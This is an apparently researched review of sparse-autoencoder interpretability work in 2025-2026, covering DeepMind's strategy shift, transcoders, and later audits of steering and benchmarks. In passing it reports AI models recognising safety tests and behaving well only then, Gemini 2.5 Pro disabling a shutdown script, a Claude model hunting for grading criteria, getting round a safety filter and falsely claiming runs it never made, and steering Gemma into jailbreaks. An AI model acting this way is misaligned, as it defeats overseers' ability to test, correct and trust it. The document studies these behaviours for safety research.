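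## How researchers and laboratories moved their effort after March 2025

Some researchers had turned away from SAEs before DeepMind's team did. By the end of 2024 Lee Sharkey, who had helped produce the first widely read SAE result, was working with colleagues at Apollo Research on a method that decomposes a model's weights, the numbers set by training, whereas an SAE decomposes its activations. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* (2024), an annual survey of AI safety research, describes their approach as more careful than SAEs and more compatible with how a network computes. Adrià Garriga-Alonso, a researcher at the safety organisation FAR.AI, wrote in *The Sparse Autoencoders bubble has popped, but they are still promising* (2025) that Sharkey's group moved away from SAEs for theoretical reasons.

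Garriga-Alonso still places the turning point at DeepMind's announcement, and describes the team as stopping work on SAEs and starting on probes. The team's own wording was milder. It wrote that it was moving effort away from fundamental SAE research for the moment, would keep using SAEs as a tool, and wanted others to continue. But people left out most of these qualifications when they told Garriga-Alonso that SAEs don't work and implied that he should find something else to do.

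### Had researchers overcorrected?

Garriga-Alonso thought that SAEs "kind of work now". Much of what they find is uninterpretable, but a good portion is interpretable, and they account for about 80% of the variance in a model's activations. Researchers can allow for the other 20% by writing the activations as the SAE's reconstruction plus an error, *x = x̂ + ε*, and treating *ε* as one more part of the model when they trace how the model reached an answer. The error hardly matters if the answer depends mainly on the SAE's latents, and if it depends on *ε*, the researchers at least know that the SAE has missed something. Garriga-Alonso credits this method to Sam Marks's work.

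He had less to say about the losses to simple baselines. He blamed the result on random networks mostly on the automatic descriptions, which he expects to improve as language models do. That is a fair reply to that experiment, but it does not apply to the probing study of 113 datasets, which chose latents by their activity and did not depend on descriptions. His ideas for better SAEs, mostly untried, included using the model's attention weights or reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) to choose latents. He also admitted that SAEs had not helped his research, which used networks small enough to analyse by hand, and that he had avoided disappointment by ignoring the excitement of 2024.

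He bases his argument on the premise that finding a model's concepts is the only way to make progress towards fully understanding how it thinks. A researcher who wants that understanding has little reason to give up SAEs just because a probe detects harmful prompts better, since a probe can't list the concepts nobody thought to look for. The case for continuing to work on SAEs is much weaker for anyone who doubts that full understanding is possible. During 2025 the dispute moved from the method to this broader question.

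In a May 2025 essay, Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and Laura Hiscott called the whole search for mechanistic explanations misguided. They argued that neural networks are complex systems, and that nobody should expect to reduce them to a set of parts simple enough for a person to follow. They preferred to start from broad patterns in a model's activations. The SAE results fit this view, because linear probes, a tool of the kind they recommended, outperformed SAEs. But those results compared tools on particular tasks. They show that the best-funded attempt at a complete explanation had produced few practical gains so far, not that such an explanation is impossible.

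### Anthropic turns to transcoders

In the same month as DeepMind's announcement, Emmanuel Ameisen, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic published a method called circuit tracing, which relies on transcoders. An SAE takes a layer's activations and rebuilds the same activations. A transcoder takes the numbers *x* that enter one component of the model and predicts the numbers *m(x)* that come out. Its encoder and decoder work like an SAE's, with the same penalty on active latents, and only the target changes. If *ŷ* is the transcoder's prediction, training reduces

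*L = ‖m(x) − ŷ‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ*

The new target makes it possible to follow a computation. Suppose a model has to complete the sentence "The capital of the state containing Dallas is". SAEs might show that a "Dallas" latent is active before some component and a "Texas" latent after it. They would not show that the first led to the second, because the component between them is as hard to read as ever. A transcoder stands in for that component. Each of its latents reads one direction in the activations and writes another. If researchers hold the attention weights and a few scaling factors fixed, latent *i* adds

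*fᵢ (dᵢ · eⱼ)*

to the input of a later latent *j*, where *dᵢ* is the direction that *i* writes and *eⱼ* the direction that *j* reads.

If the "Texas" latent has a strength of 2.0 and the two directions have a product of 0.6, it adds 1.2 to a later latent that pushes the model to answer "Austin". The "Austin" latent also receives 0.9 from a latent for naming capitals and has a constant of −1.0, so its strength is 1.1. Without "Texas", the sum would be −0.1, ReLU would turn that into zero, and the push towards "Austin" would disappear. Researchers can draw these contributions as a graph and test it by suppressing "Texas" in the real model. Anthropic used "cross-layer" transcoders, in which each latent could write to every later layer, and found that Claude 3.5 Haiku sometimes chooses a rhyme before it writes the line that leads up to it.

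Anthropic had stopped treating a list of concepts as the end product, a real change from 2024, but in most other respects it was increasing its commitment to the ideas behind SAEs. Transcoders depend on the same assumption as SAEs, that a few active entries from a large dictionary can stand in for what a model does, and they apply it to a harder problem. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Sparse Coding*, the 2025 entry on SAE work in the same annual series, counts circuit tracing as part of that work. DeepMind's team had classed transcoders with SAEs when it made its announcement, and in December it still thought the two had similar strengths and weaknesses.

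Circuit tracing also cannot have been a response to DeepMind, since a project of that size takes far longer than a few weeks. The paper has 27 authors, whereas Anthropic (2024) had put its entire interpretability team at 17 people the previous spring. One of the 27 is Wes Gurnee, whose 2024 warning about reconstruction errors had been among the better-known criticisms of SAEs. Anthropic had seen much the same weaknesses in SAEs as DeepMind, but it built the next version instead of moving people to other work as DeepMind did.

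### From one method to the whole goal

Neel Nanda, who leads DeepMind's interpretability team, commented publicly often enough for readers to follow how his opinion changed. In July 2024, about eight months before the announcement, he contributed to *How the AI safety technical landscape has changed in the last year*, a collection of practitioners' views. He called SAEs a really big deal and very promising, but said they had not yet conclusively proved themselves.

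Robert Wiblin interviewed Neel Nanda for the 80,000 Hours podcast in July 2025. By then Nanda thought the most ambitious form of mechanistic interpretability, reverse-engineering a whole model, was probably dead. Wiblin summarised the shift as one from a "low chance of incredibly big deal" to a "high chance of medium big deal". Nanda did not expect any single method to guarantee that a model is safe, and wanted developers to combine several imperfect ones. He said sparse autoencoders (SAEs) had been the field's biggest bet and had fallen short of expectations. He also thought mechanistic interpretability, which he had helped found, was probably too popular compared with other safety research.

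Nanda became more positive, or at least more exact, about what SAEs are good for. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk from December 2025, he said that SAEs are "actually pretty great" when researchers don't know what is happening inside a model and need hypotheses, but that probes and steering work better when researchers already know which concept they want to detect or change. The March announcement had suggested this distinction with its story about the question marks in the harmful-intent data, and by December it was the team's settled view.

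### DeepMind's change of strategy

The day before the talk, the team had set out a new strategy in a pair of posts. The team was giving up complete reverse engineering as its main aim. It would instead pick problems that matter for the safe arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the full range of human cognitive abilities, and use whatever methods worked, including those that don't involve looking inside the model.

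The team gave two main reasons. First, models had improved so much that researchers could now observe behaviour they had previously only imagined. Second, interpretability had produced useful tools, but every success the team could point to came from partly understanding a model, and complete understanding seemed as distant as before. Larger SAEs, for example, kept revealing concepts that smaller ones had left in their reconstruction error. The team suspected that networks contain some legible structure that drives most behaviour, plus a long tail of messy rules of thumb that nobody had made much progress in understanding. It also thought AGI might arrive fairly soon, which would reduce the value of research that needs decades.

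Its favourite example came from Anthropic's usual safety tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the rate of misbehaviour fell to 0%. The model had learned to recognise tests and behaved well because it recognised them. Jack Lindsey's five-person group used a simple method that involved no averaging or elaborate training. As Nanda describes it, they took the difference between the activations on a prompt saying the model was in a test and one saying it was talking to a real user, and subtracted that difference while the model ran. Misbehaviour then rose to about 8%.

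SAEs did no better than this simple subtraction, although DeepMind's team says that in 2024 it would have predicted that they would make it easier to steer a model away from such an abstract concept. The team was careful about the 8%, because the subtracted direction might also contain something related to misbehaviour, in which case the steering could have caused some of what it seemed to reveal. The team did not think this had happened, but a single case can't rule it out.

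### Proxy tasks

To avoid repeating what it regarded as the mistakes of 2024, the team proposed to tie every project to a "proxy task", an objective test on today's models that tracks progress towards a goal nobody can test directly yet. Researchers start with the real goal, such as preventing future models from noticing that they are being tested. They then choose a task on a current model, such as suppressing that awareness in Sonnet 4.5, and ask whether success would persuade them that they had come closer to the goal. If not, they need a different task. Reconstruction error, the team's main measure for much of 2024, fails this check.

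A proxy task can also test understanding. In an exercise that Sam Marks and colleagues ran at Anthropic, one group trained a model to have a hidden objective and other researchers tried to discover it. Such tests can mislead if the benchmark is badly chosen. For example, a lie detector that responds only when a model openly writes that it should lie would score perfectly on such a benchmark but miss any careful deception.

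The team also advised researchers to try the simplest method first. In its own example, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that was about to shut it down, even when told to allow the shutdown. Nanda had worried that this might be a real sign of danger. A colleague read the model's written reasoning and found confusion about whether finishing its maths problems took priority. When the researchers specified that the shutdown came first, the model always complied. Nanda told Wiblin that the team ended the project there.

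The team said it had moved effort away from SAEs because they did not seem useful enough to justify how much the field was investing in them. It doubted that it could have reached this conclusion with any confidence without practical tasks. A new use for SAEs, or a way to train them with fewer resources, could therefore reverse the conclusion. The team was still keen on some SAE research, such as looking for evidence of scheming, though it noted that plenty of people were already doing that.

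Not all researchers agreed on when to use objective tasks. Lindsey told the DeepMind team that he finds them useful for checking a result at the end, but not much help along the way. His group tends to start from an odd behaviour and try everything until someone understands it. Since that group supplied DeepMind's best example, such tasks are probably better for guarding against self-deception than for making discoveries.

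### Replies to the new strategy

Some readers thought DeepMind had given up too much. One commenter objected to choosing research by its expected impact, arguing that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would be used and would have achieved less if they had considered only plans likely to bring benefits within ten years. The commenter felt that much of the AI safety field had stopped trying to solve the problem and now aimed for small reductions in risk. When Rohin Shah of DeepMind objected, the commenter clarified that the complaint was mainly about other parts of the field. Shah argued that nearly all progress comes from incremental work and that many people sincerely expect such work to reduce the risk a good deal.

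The team had anticipated part of this. It accepted that the most important discoveries might come from undirected curiosity, and said its members disagreed about how much curiosity-driven research to support. It argued that, because most interpretability researchers already prefer basic science, the next person to join the field would add more as a pragmatist. The team had less support for this argument, which depends on how many people do each kind of work, and admitted that it found it hard to tell whether ambitious reverse engineering was really overcrowded.

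Hendrycks made the opposite complaint, that the change had come too late. He thanked Nanda for announcing it, since most people who change direction do so quietly, but wrote that the outcome had been entirely foreseeable. He blamed a culture of "genius worship" around Chris Olah, the Anthropic co-founder who did most to establish the field. Hendrycks had deliberately left interpretability out of a 2021 list of open problems in machine-learning safety, which shows he was sceptical before anyone had applied an SAE to a language model. But this was a general doubt that did not specify what would go wrong with SAEs, and doubts about ambitious research programmes are likely to prove right. The DeepMind team partly agreed with him, saying that Shah and others had been right about much of this well before the team was.

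Christopher Potts, one of the people the team thanked for early warnings, took a gentler view of the field. His *Methodological disaster zone* is a set of notes on a song that makes fun of sparse coding, the family of methods that includes SAEs. He says interpretability researchers do more "hand-wringing" over their methods and minor setbacks than researchers in any other field of AI. He thinks the other fields should be more introspective, and doesn't take the hand-wringing as a sign that interpretability is in worse shape.

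### What the laboratories went on using

DeepMind continued to produce SAEs. In December 2025, the month of the new strategy, it released Gemma Scope 2, a collection of SAEs and transcoders for its Gemma 3 models, from the smallest to the 27-billion-parameter version. This is consistent with what the team had said in March. A public collection helps other people continue the work, and a few engineers with enough computing power can build one without much new research into the method. Judged by its releases alone, however, DeepMind's opinion of SAEs would have seemed unchanged.

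Anthropic never announced a change of direction, and 13 months after DeepMind's post it was using SAEs more widely than before. Its April 2026 *System Card* for Claude Mythos Preview describes an SAE trained on a layer about two thirds of the way through the model. Researchers picked latents for concepts such as deception, cheating on tasks, distress and awareness of being tested. They sampled transcripts from the model's training and flagged those in which one of these latents was more active than in 99% of a comparison set. Another Claude model sorted the flagged transcripts into groups and discarded uninteresting groups, such as those where the text merely mentioned deception. People read the most worrying groups. This was the first time Anthropic had done this on such a scale.

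The monitoring found real problems. In one transcript, a latent for "strategic manipulation" became active while the model searched the file system for its grading criteria, which it eventually found. In another, a latent for guilt over wrongdoing was active while the model, which had no tool for deleting files, emptied them instead.

Anthropic's monitoring, however, looked for known concepts, the kind of task on which probes had outperformed SAEs. Anthropic chose the latents with pairs of contrasting examples, and the same pairs could have trained a linear probe for each concept. Its account of the monitoring includes no such comparison, so readers can't tell whether the SAE found anything that probes, or a language model reading the transcripts, would have missed. An SAE does have the practical advantage that, once it is trained, researchers can monitor a new concept without training anything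 else. Anthropic's researchers did add latents that they came across while studying individual transcripts.

SAEs were also only one of several tools in that audit. The researchers computed directions for emotions and personality traits by contrasting activations, much as Lindsey's group had done for test awareness. They also used a newer method in which a language model learns to describe an activation in English. The tools gave conflicting evidence in one case, where a safety filter had stopped Claude from writing a dangerous setting into a script and Claude planned a way round it. SAE latents for secrecy and policy violations were active, which suggests deliberate concealment, but the English descriptions indicated that the model considered its workaround legitimate. Anthropic concluded that the model represented its action as getting round a check, but not as wrong.

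Natural language autoencoders have since replaced SAEs in much of this work. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) says that the company learned a great deal from SAEs, but that trained researchers still have to interpret their output carefully, while the new tool produces text that anyone can read. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published in September, describes an audit in which a Claude-based investigator read transcripts with the help of the tool's descriptions, as in the earlier audit of Claude Opus 5. It does not mention SAEs in that part of the audit. One finding concerned a reply in which the model said its new game strategy had won "in my runs", although the descriptions of its activations correctly indicated that it had run nothing.

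Anthropic's auditors seem to have moved on from SAEs because a more convenient method became available. Criticism may also have played a part, since Subhash Kantamneni, who led the study of 113 datasets, is the second author of the paper on the new method. The new method brings back the old problem of explanations that are convincing but may be wrong. Anthropic warned in April that the method's English descriptions may include invented details, and a fluent sentence about what a model is thinking is even easier to believe than an attention heatmap.

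### Counting people and papers

The annual reviews contain the only figures comparable over several years. They estimate full-time equivalents, so two people who each spend half their time on SAEs count as one.

| Edition | Entry | Full-time equivalents | Outputs listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Complete reverse engineering (no separate SAE entry) | "80?" | – |
| 2024 | SAEs and related methods | 10–50 | 17 |
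| 2025 | SAEs and related methods | 50–100 | 43 |
| 2025 | Pragmatic interpretability | 30–60 | 3 |

*Estimates from the annual reviews; the outputs are a count of the works each entry lists.*

If the figures are taken literally, the number of people working on SAEs rose in the year DeepMind moved its effort elsewhere, and more people worked on SAEs than on the pragmatic work DeepMind recommended. Nanda told Wiblin that mechanistic interpretability had grown to a couple of hundred people, so between a quarter and a half of the field would have been working on SAEs.

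The figures are weak evidence. The ranges for 2024 and 2025 meet at 50, so there may have been no growth. The 2023 figure, from *shallow review of live agendas in alignment and safety*, covers a much broader category and has a question mark in the original. The reviewers use only public information. They spent about one hour on each entry in 2024 and about two in 2025, when they also searched preprints more thoroughly, and a longer search will find more papers. In 2025 the company AE Studio complained that the three titles listed for its work were made up, although the links were correct. The 2025 edition covers the year to 30 November, which includes almost four months before DeepMind's announcement.

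Researchers can also work on SAEs without believing in them. In 2025, Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's examples of people working on SAEs include Thomas Heap and Tim Lawson, who had shown that SAEs trained on random networks get good scores. The 43 outputs it lists include the study of 113 datasets and both papers that questioned whether SAEs find a model's real concepts. Criticism of SAEs therefore adds to the count of work on them, which makes the method look more popular.

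No later edition extends the series through 2026, so these lists can't show whether the number of papers has fallen since. Research on SAEs continued. Jørgensen and Hansen's work on steering appeared in 2026, as did Anthropic's large-scale monitoring.

The 2024 edition of *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety* gives ten people as examples of SAE researchers, and only Leo Gao of OpenAI reappears in the 2025 list. The new list drops Nanda, Rajamanoharan and Conmy of DeepMind and adds Ameisen, Lindsey and Adam Pearce of Anthropic. Nanda, Sharkey and Marks now appear under *Pragmatic interpretability*. These are only examples, but they match what the researchers had said about where they were going. Publications changed more slowly. Nanda, who had announced the move away from SAEs in March, co-authored 12 of the 43 works on SAEs listed for 2025. Many of those projects must have begun before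 the announcement, and two of them are among the critical studies of early 2025.

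## Later experiments that tested the pessimism about sparse autoencoders

The pessimism of early 2025 came from experiments published within a few months of each other, most of which used the same collection of SAEs. Researchers have since repeated some of the comparisons with better-chosen latents and checked whether the usual tests of SAEs measure what people assumed.

### Known and unknown concepts

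In *Position*, first posted in June 2025, Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) argued that SAEs do badly when a researcher names a concept in advance and wants to detect it, steer towards it or remove it, but do well when the researcher wants to find out which concept matters. That concept may be a familiar one. An analyst knows what surprise is, for example, but may not know that it predicts clicks on a headline.

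Peng and colleagues give sensible reasons for the difference. An SAE computes its latents from the model's activations, so the latents can't contain more information than a probe can already get from those activations. Prompting steers well because developers train models to follow instructions. But neither a probe nor a prompt produces a list of candidate concepts. Errors also do less harm in discovery, because once a latent has suggested a concept, the researcher can check the idea without the SAE by labeling the texts for that concept directly. A latent can therefore lead to a correct hypothesis even if it misses half of its cases and would make a poor detector.

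The failures they list all fit. The 113 classification tasks, the steering benchmark AxBench and the unlearning test each started from a known concept.

In the main success, Movva and others trained an SAE on text embeddings, which are lists of numbers that summarise whole texts. They selected the latents that best predicted an outcome, such as how much engagement a headline received, and had a language model describe them. This produced more statistically significant hypotheses than prompting a language model, topic modelling or using the embeddings without an SAE, and human raters found the hypotheses more helpful. SAEs therefore beat several baselines at discovery, but one of the people making the argument led the study. The result is also about analysing text, and doesn't show that SAEs reveal how a language model works.

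The other main success is Anthropic's circuit tracing, which used transcoders. Besides the planned rhymes, Anthropic's researchers found that a model adding 36 and 59 combines a latent for sums of roughly 40 and 50 with one for a final digit of 5. Nobody would have thought to train a probe for either. But Peng and colleagues cite no baseline for this case, so it shows that the method can discover things, but not that a simpler method would have missed them.

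Some results don't fit the division well. Finding a fault in a dataset is a discovery, but Kantamneni and colleagues found the same faults with an ordinary probe as with SAEs. Other studies found that SAEs give readable latents on random networks and different latents when retrained, and neither finding concerns either kind of task. Peng and colleagues also cite recent successes with known concepts, and they accept that someone who considers known concepts more important has little reason to return to SAEs. A safety team that wants to detect harmful requests is in that position.

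### Choosing latents that steer

The steering results of early 2025 were the easiest to challenge, because Wu and colleagues had themselves found that many latents had poor labels. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) also pointed out that researchers usually choose a latent by looking at the texts that activate it, even though a latent that detects a concept doesn't necessarily make the model write about it.

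To find latents that do, they first list the words that a latent's direction should promote, by passing the direction through the model's final layer. They then give the model a neutral opening, "In my experience,", and amplify the latent strongly. If the best-placed word on the list has rank *r* in a vocabulary of *V* words and probability *p*, they compute

*(1 − r/V) · p*

with and without the amplification. The difference is the latent's output score. It is close to 1 if amplifying the latent makes one of its words almost certain to come next.

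One latent in Gemma 2 responded to the word "primary" but had an output score of 0.000005. Turning it up had no useful effect, and eventually the model began repeating "school", as if continuing from "primary". A latent for hair had an output score of 0.81, and turning it up moderately made the model write a fluent sentence about a girl whose hair was a mess. Latents in early layers mostly detect words, those in late layers mostly promote them, and few do both.

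Arad and colleagues then removed latents with low output scores and ran AxBench on Gemma 2 9B:

| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| Fine-tuning (LoRA) | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| Difference in means | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| SAE, as tested by Wu and colleagues | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE, as tested by Arad and colleagues, no filter | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE, as tested by Arad and colleagues, output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |

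*Steering scores from 0 to 2. The first four rows are the results of Wu and colleagues.*

Arad and colleagues describe this as a two- to threefold improvement, but the filter raised their own unfiltered score by a factor of 1.9 at layer 20 and only 1.2 at layer 31. The rest must come from other differences between the two set-ups. The filter also makes the comparison with other methods uneven. Each latent in AxBench has its own concept, so removing a latent removes a concept. The filtered SAEs were therefore tested only on concepts they could steer towards, while the other methods were tested on all 500. The unfiltered result avoids this problem, and it was slightly worse than difference in means at layer 20 and much better at layer 31.

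Later work improved the selection of latents further. *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?* (ICLR 2026) reports that choosing latents by how much they change the model's next-word prediction improved steering by 52.5% over choosing them by output score. It also reports only a weak relation between how interpretable an SAE is and how well it steers, with a rank correlation (Kendall's τ) of about 0.30. The relation disappeared among the latents that steered best. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports better steering from groups of similar latents than from the top-scoring ones alone.

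### Steering with supervised labels

Jørgensen and Hansen changed the labels as well as the latents. They took posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, where users tag their questions with topics such as "baseball". For every latent and tag, they checked how well the latent's activity predicted the tag. They discarded tags with fewer than 50 posts and latents with very low output scores, then kept the 50 best matches. They also used 20 requests to choose each latent's steering strength, while Wu and colleagues had used ten.

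On several forums, the latents steered about as well as the LoRA baseline, which fine-tunes a model by training a small set of added weights. When asked how to say "good evening" in French, a model steered with an alcohol latent answered "Bonsoir" and then advised the user to drink responsibly, which scored 1.5 out of 2. Prompting still scored higher overall, but the gap nearly closed on the concept score alone, so the latents did bring in the right topic. They lost marks because steering made the text less fluent or less relevant. Jørgensen and Hansen call steering "controlled damage" and consider it less useful in products than in research, where it can confirm what a latent represents.

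The comparison with LoRA is unfair, because the LoRA score comes from the original 500 concepts and Jørgensen and Hansen did not train LoRA on theirs. Their concepts, which came from forum tags, were probably easier, since prompting also scored higher on them. They kept only tags that matched a latent well, which favours the SAE, and they tuned the procedure to raise AxBench's own concept score, though they left one of the two layers and four of the forums out of the tuning to guard against overfitting. The method also needs labelled data, and part of the appeal of SAEs was that they don't. When Jørgensen and Hansen tried the method on Llama 3.1 8B with a different collection of SAEs, they could not steer the model well.

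Their experiment showed that many Gemma Scope latents have the effect that a good label predicts, so Wu and colleagues had underestimated in 2025 what the SAEs contained. The experiment doesn't establish that developers should use an SAE to steer towards a concept they already have in mind.

In *When Are Sparse Feature Interventions Actually Localized?*, Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) tested another supposed advantage of SAEs, that they change a model's behaviour with a smaller disturbance to its activations. They tried to make Gemma 2 9B comply with harmful requests, either by removing SAE latents or by ordinary steering, which shifts all of a layer's activations at once. Once they applied both methods at the same layer and compared disturbances of equal size, the SAE's advantage disappeared and then reversed. Ordinary steering produced more coherent harmful replies at every size, even when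 limited to directions that the SAE could express. Heavy SAE interventions also sometimes produced gibberish that an automatic judge counted as a successful jailbreak. In a smaller model, a second judge did not confirm most of the SAE's successes.

*Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (Morise, November 2026) reports the most favourable recent result. Morise had models write a question about a topic and used an SAE to control the type of question, such as one about causes or alternatives. On Gemma 2 9B, steering produced the intended type more often than a written instruction for five of the seven types. This is a rare win over prompting, but the task is narrow, and Morise built each steering vector from more than 10,000 examples. The reported scores are also the best from a range of steering strengths, so steering had many attempts at each type.

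### Partly random autoencoders

Better steering would not show that SAEs find a model's real concepts. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, February 2026) tested in two ways whether they do.

They began with artificial data, as Conjecture had in 2022, but used 3,200 true directions in 100 dimensions, or 32 per dimension instead of two. This is closer to the size of the dictionaries researchers use on real models. Some directions were common and others very rare, as concepts are in text. Four SAE designs each captured about 71% of the variance, but three found only 7% to 9% of the true directions, nearly all of them common ones. The fourth, which keeps a fixed number of latents per input, found 43%. Good reconstruction is therefore poor evidence that an SAE has found the true directions, at least in data of this kind.

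Nobody knows the true directions in a real model, so for real models the researchers compared ordinary SAEs with partly random ones. One version had random decoder directions that training could not change. Another had a random encoder, so chance determined which inputs each latent responded to most. In the third, "soft-frozen" version, each decoder direction could move a little but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. If the usual tests measure learned concepts, an ordinary SAE should beat all three easily.

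| Version | Variance captured | Probing with one latent | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SAE | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Random decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Random encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

*Results of Korznikov and colleagues for one SAE design on a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B, averaged over three training runs.*

Korznikov and colleagues report that their baselines match ordinary SAEs on interpretability (0.87 against 0.90), probing (0.69 against 0.72) and causal editing (0.73 against 0.72). Causal editing measures whether a researcher can change one fact about something, such as the country Paris is in, without changing others, such as its language. No single baseline achieved all three scores. The probing score comes from the SAE with the random decoder, which was much worse at editing, and the editing score comes from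 the soft-frozen version, which was worse at probing.

The soft-frozen version is also less random than it sounds. Suppose a latent starts in a random direction *r*, and a real concept has a perpendicular direction *f*. The latent can move to 0.8*r* + 0.6*f* without breaking the rule, which gives it a similarity of 0.6 to the concept. Two random directions in this model typically have a similarity of about 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues correctly calculate that a random direction has almost no chance of starting with a similarity of at least 0.8 to a given concept, but training can still move the latent a good part of the way. When they raised the limit to 0.95, which leaves room for a similarity of about 0.3, the causal editing score fell only to 0.68 and the probing score to 0.64.

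Ordinary SAEs usually did better. Across two layers of Gemma and one of Llama, they were significantly better in 21 of 30 probing comparisons and 20 of 30 causal editing comparisons, despite only three training runs each. On two of those three layers, however, the editing test barely distinguished the versions. All of them scored between 0.48 and 0.53, and an edit that did nothing would get 0.5, because the score averages success at changing the target with success at leaving the rest alone.

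The random encoder's result is the hardest for defenders of SAEs to explain away. Guessing scores 0.5 on the probing test. Measured from that baseline, an SAE whose encoder learned only its thresholds achieved more than 60% of the ordinary SAE's improvement. Among over 70,000 latents, some will match almost any concept by chance. Korznikov and colleagues criticize the tests and say that their criticism is "not a verdict against SAEs".

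### What the benchmarks can detect

Three months later, David Chanin, who had helped to identify feature absorption, audited SAEBench, the standard collection of SAE tests, in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026). In one check, Chanin deliberately damaged an SAE by shuffling its decoder, so that each latent kept its encoder but received another latent's direction. A latent that responds to French might then write the direction for legal text. Such an SAE is useless for reconstruction or steering, so a good test of overall quality should give it a terrible score.

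| Test | Intact SAE | Shuffled decoder | Random weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probing, small set of tasks | 0.858 | 0.857 | 0.744 |
| Probing, 113 tasks | 0.881 | 0.881 | 0.745 |
| Interpretability | 0.790 | 0.790 | 0.694 |
| Causal editing | 0.697 | 0.290 | 0.291 |
| Removing a spurious correlation | 0.208 | −0.002 | −0.002 |
| Targeted damage to classifiers | 0.046 | 0.004 | 0.002 |

*Scores reported by Chanin for an SAE from Gemma Scope.*

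Half of the tests did not detect the damage at all, because they depend only on when latents are active, not on the decoder. The other half detected it, but two of those have worse problems. One trains a classifier on data in which, for example, all the doctors are men, and measures whether removing the latents for gender removes the bias. The other measures whether removing the latents for one profession harms the classifier for that profession more than the classifiers for other professions. When Chanin removed 500 latents at a time, both scores fell as the SAE received more training. On artificial data, the bias test ranked a perfect SAE below 11 of 35 imperfect ones. Chanin recommends that researchers stop using either test.

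The remaining tests can separate very different SAEs but not similar ones. Chanin trained four variants of one design three times each. Only seven of 34 measures reliably distinguished the variants, and four of those measured reconstruction. On many of the others, the best variant depended on the random starting weights. The most reliable test of usefulness was based on the 113 datasets Kantamneni and colleagues had collected.

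These findings weaken several favourable claims. A high score for interpretability or probing doesn't show whether a latent's direction is right, so it isn't evidence that the latent will steer the model. Developers of new SAE designs have also relied on small improvements in these scores, and many of those improvements may have been noise.

Some unfavourable claims about SAEs are weaker too. An SAE with a random decoder can do well on tests that don't use the decoder, so its near-tie with ordinary SAEs on probing is less surprising than it seems. The result for the random encoder still stands, because these tests do use the encoder. Kantamneni and colleagues had found no significant gain from newer SAE designs, but small improvements are hard to detect even with their relatively reliable test.

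Chanin's audit has much less bearing on the experiments that persuaded DeepMind. Those experiments compared how well SAEs and other methods, such as linear probes, performed tasks like detecting harmful prompts. The result doesn't depend on whether the score also measures the quality of the SAE's dictionary.

### Rare concepts in different words

A safety monitor needs latents that respond to rare concepts however people express them. In *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (September 2026), Huang, Jiang and colleagues measured how often a latent that was active on a text stayed active on a paraphrase. Their SAEs, trained on GPT-2, kept only the *k* highest-scoring latents. In the largest SAE, common latents stayed active 96% of the time, but rare latents (those active on 0.5% to 5% of inputs) stayed active only 59%.

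Researchers who scale up SAEs of this kind usually enlarge the dictionary and raise *k* together, so Huang and colleagues varied the two separately. Raising *k* from 32 to 128 lowered the figure for rare latents from 65% to 50% on average, while dictionary size made almost no difference. With a larger *k*, more latents score close to the cut-off, so a slight change of wording can push one below it. Raising *k* also improved reconstruction, so a researcher who chose *k* by reconstruction error would have made rare latents less dependable.

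Some of these losses may be harmless, because a latent that tracks a particular word should switch off when that word is removed. Huang and colleagues raised the figure by nearly nine percentage points by adding a training term that keeps active latents ranked above their closest competitors on the paraphrase. The problem can therefore be partly fixed, as absorption was, but a monitor built on the original latents would have missed many reworded cases.

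### Which beliefs have held

The belief that simpler methods work better for a known concept has held up. In the later experiments described here, no SAE beats a well-trained linear probe at detection, and prompting is still well ahead on AxBench. DeepMind's prediction that SAEs would not soon transform interpretability also looks right 21 months later. Its complaint about metrics now has more support, since researchers have learned that an SAE can capture most of the variance without finding most of the true directions.

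The belief that SAE latents are poor tools for steering has weakened considerably. Much of their low score in 2025 came from bad labels and from latents that detect a concept without promoting it. SAE latents can probably compete with other methods that edit activations, though the study by Luo and colleagues shows that an apparent advantage may vanish in a stricter comparison. People who concluded in 2025 that SAEs don't work at all went further than this evidence supports.

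Two important beliefs remain largely untested. DeepMind's team suspected that SAEs did worse on unfamiliar jailbreaks partly because the dictionaries were poor, but none of these studies repeats that experiment with better ones. The usefulness of SAEs for discovery also hasn't been tested directly inside a language model. Researchers could hide several unusual behaviours in a model and give two groups of investigators the same amount of time to find them, one using an SAE and the other using probes and transcripts. If the SAE group found more, that would be much better evidence for the division proposed by Peng and colleagues than another list of interesting latents.

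## Whether blog posts and negative-result reports sped or slowed correction

Much of the criticism of CCS and SAEs appeared on forums, and some of it never became a paper. Interpretability researchers often publish blog-first, releasing results as a web post before, or instead of, a peer-reviewed paper. In *Circuits Updates* (2024), Anthropic asks readers to treat its preliminary results like a colleague's remarks at a lab meeting, "rather than a mature paper". Google DeepMind's interpretability team modelled its updates on Anthropic's, and used them for replications, early findings and negative results that fell short of its standard for a paper.

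Blog posts should speed up correction if critics can publish within weeks, state how confident they are, and get public replies. They could also slow it down, because enthusiasts can post a claim before anyone has compared the method with a baseline, most readers already follow the site where a post appears, and they may give more weight to a famous author than to a good argument.

### Publication delays

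| Critique | Post | Paper online | Conference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jain and Wallace, on attention | – | February 2019 | June 2019 |
| Wiegreffe and Pinter, in reply | between February and August 2019 | August 2019 | November 2019 |
| Roger, on CCS | March 2023 | – | – |
| Emmons, on CCS | May 2023 | – | – |
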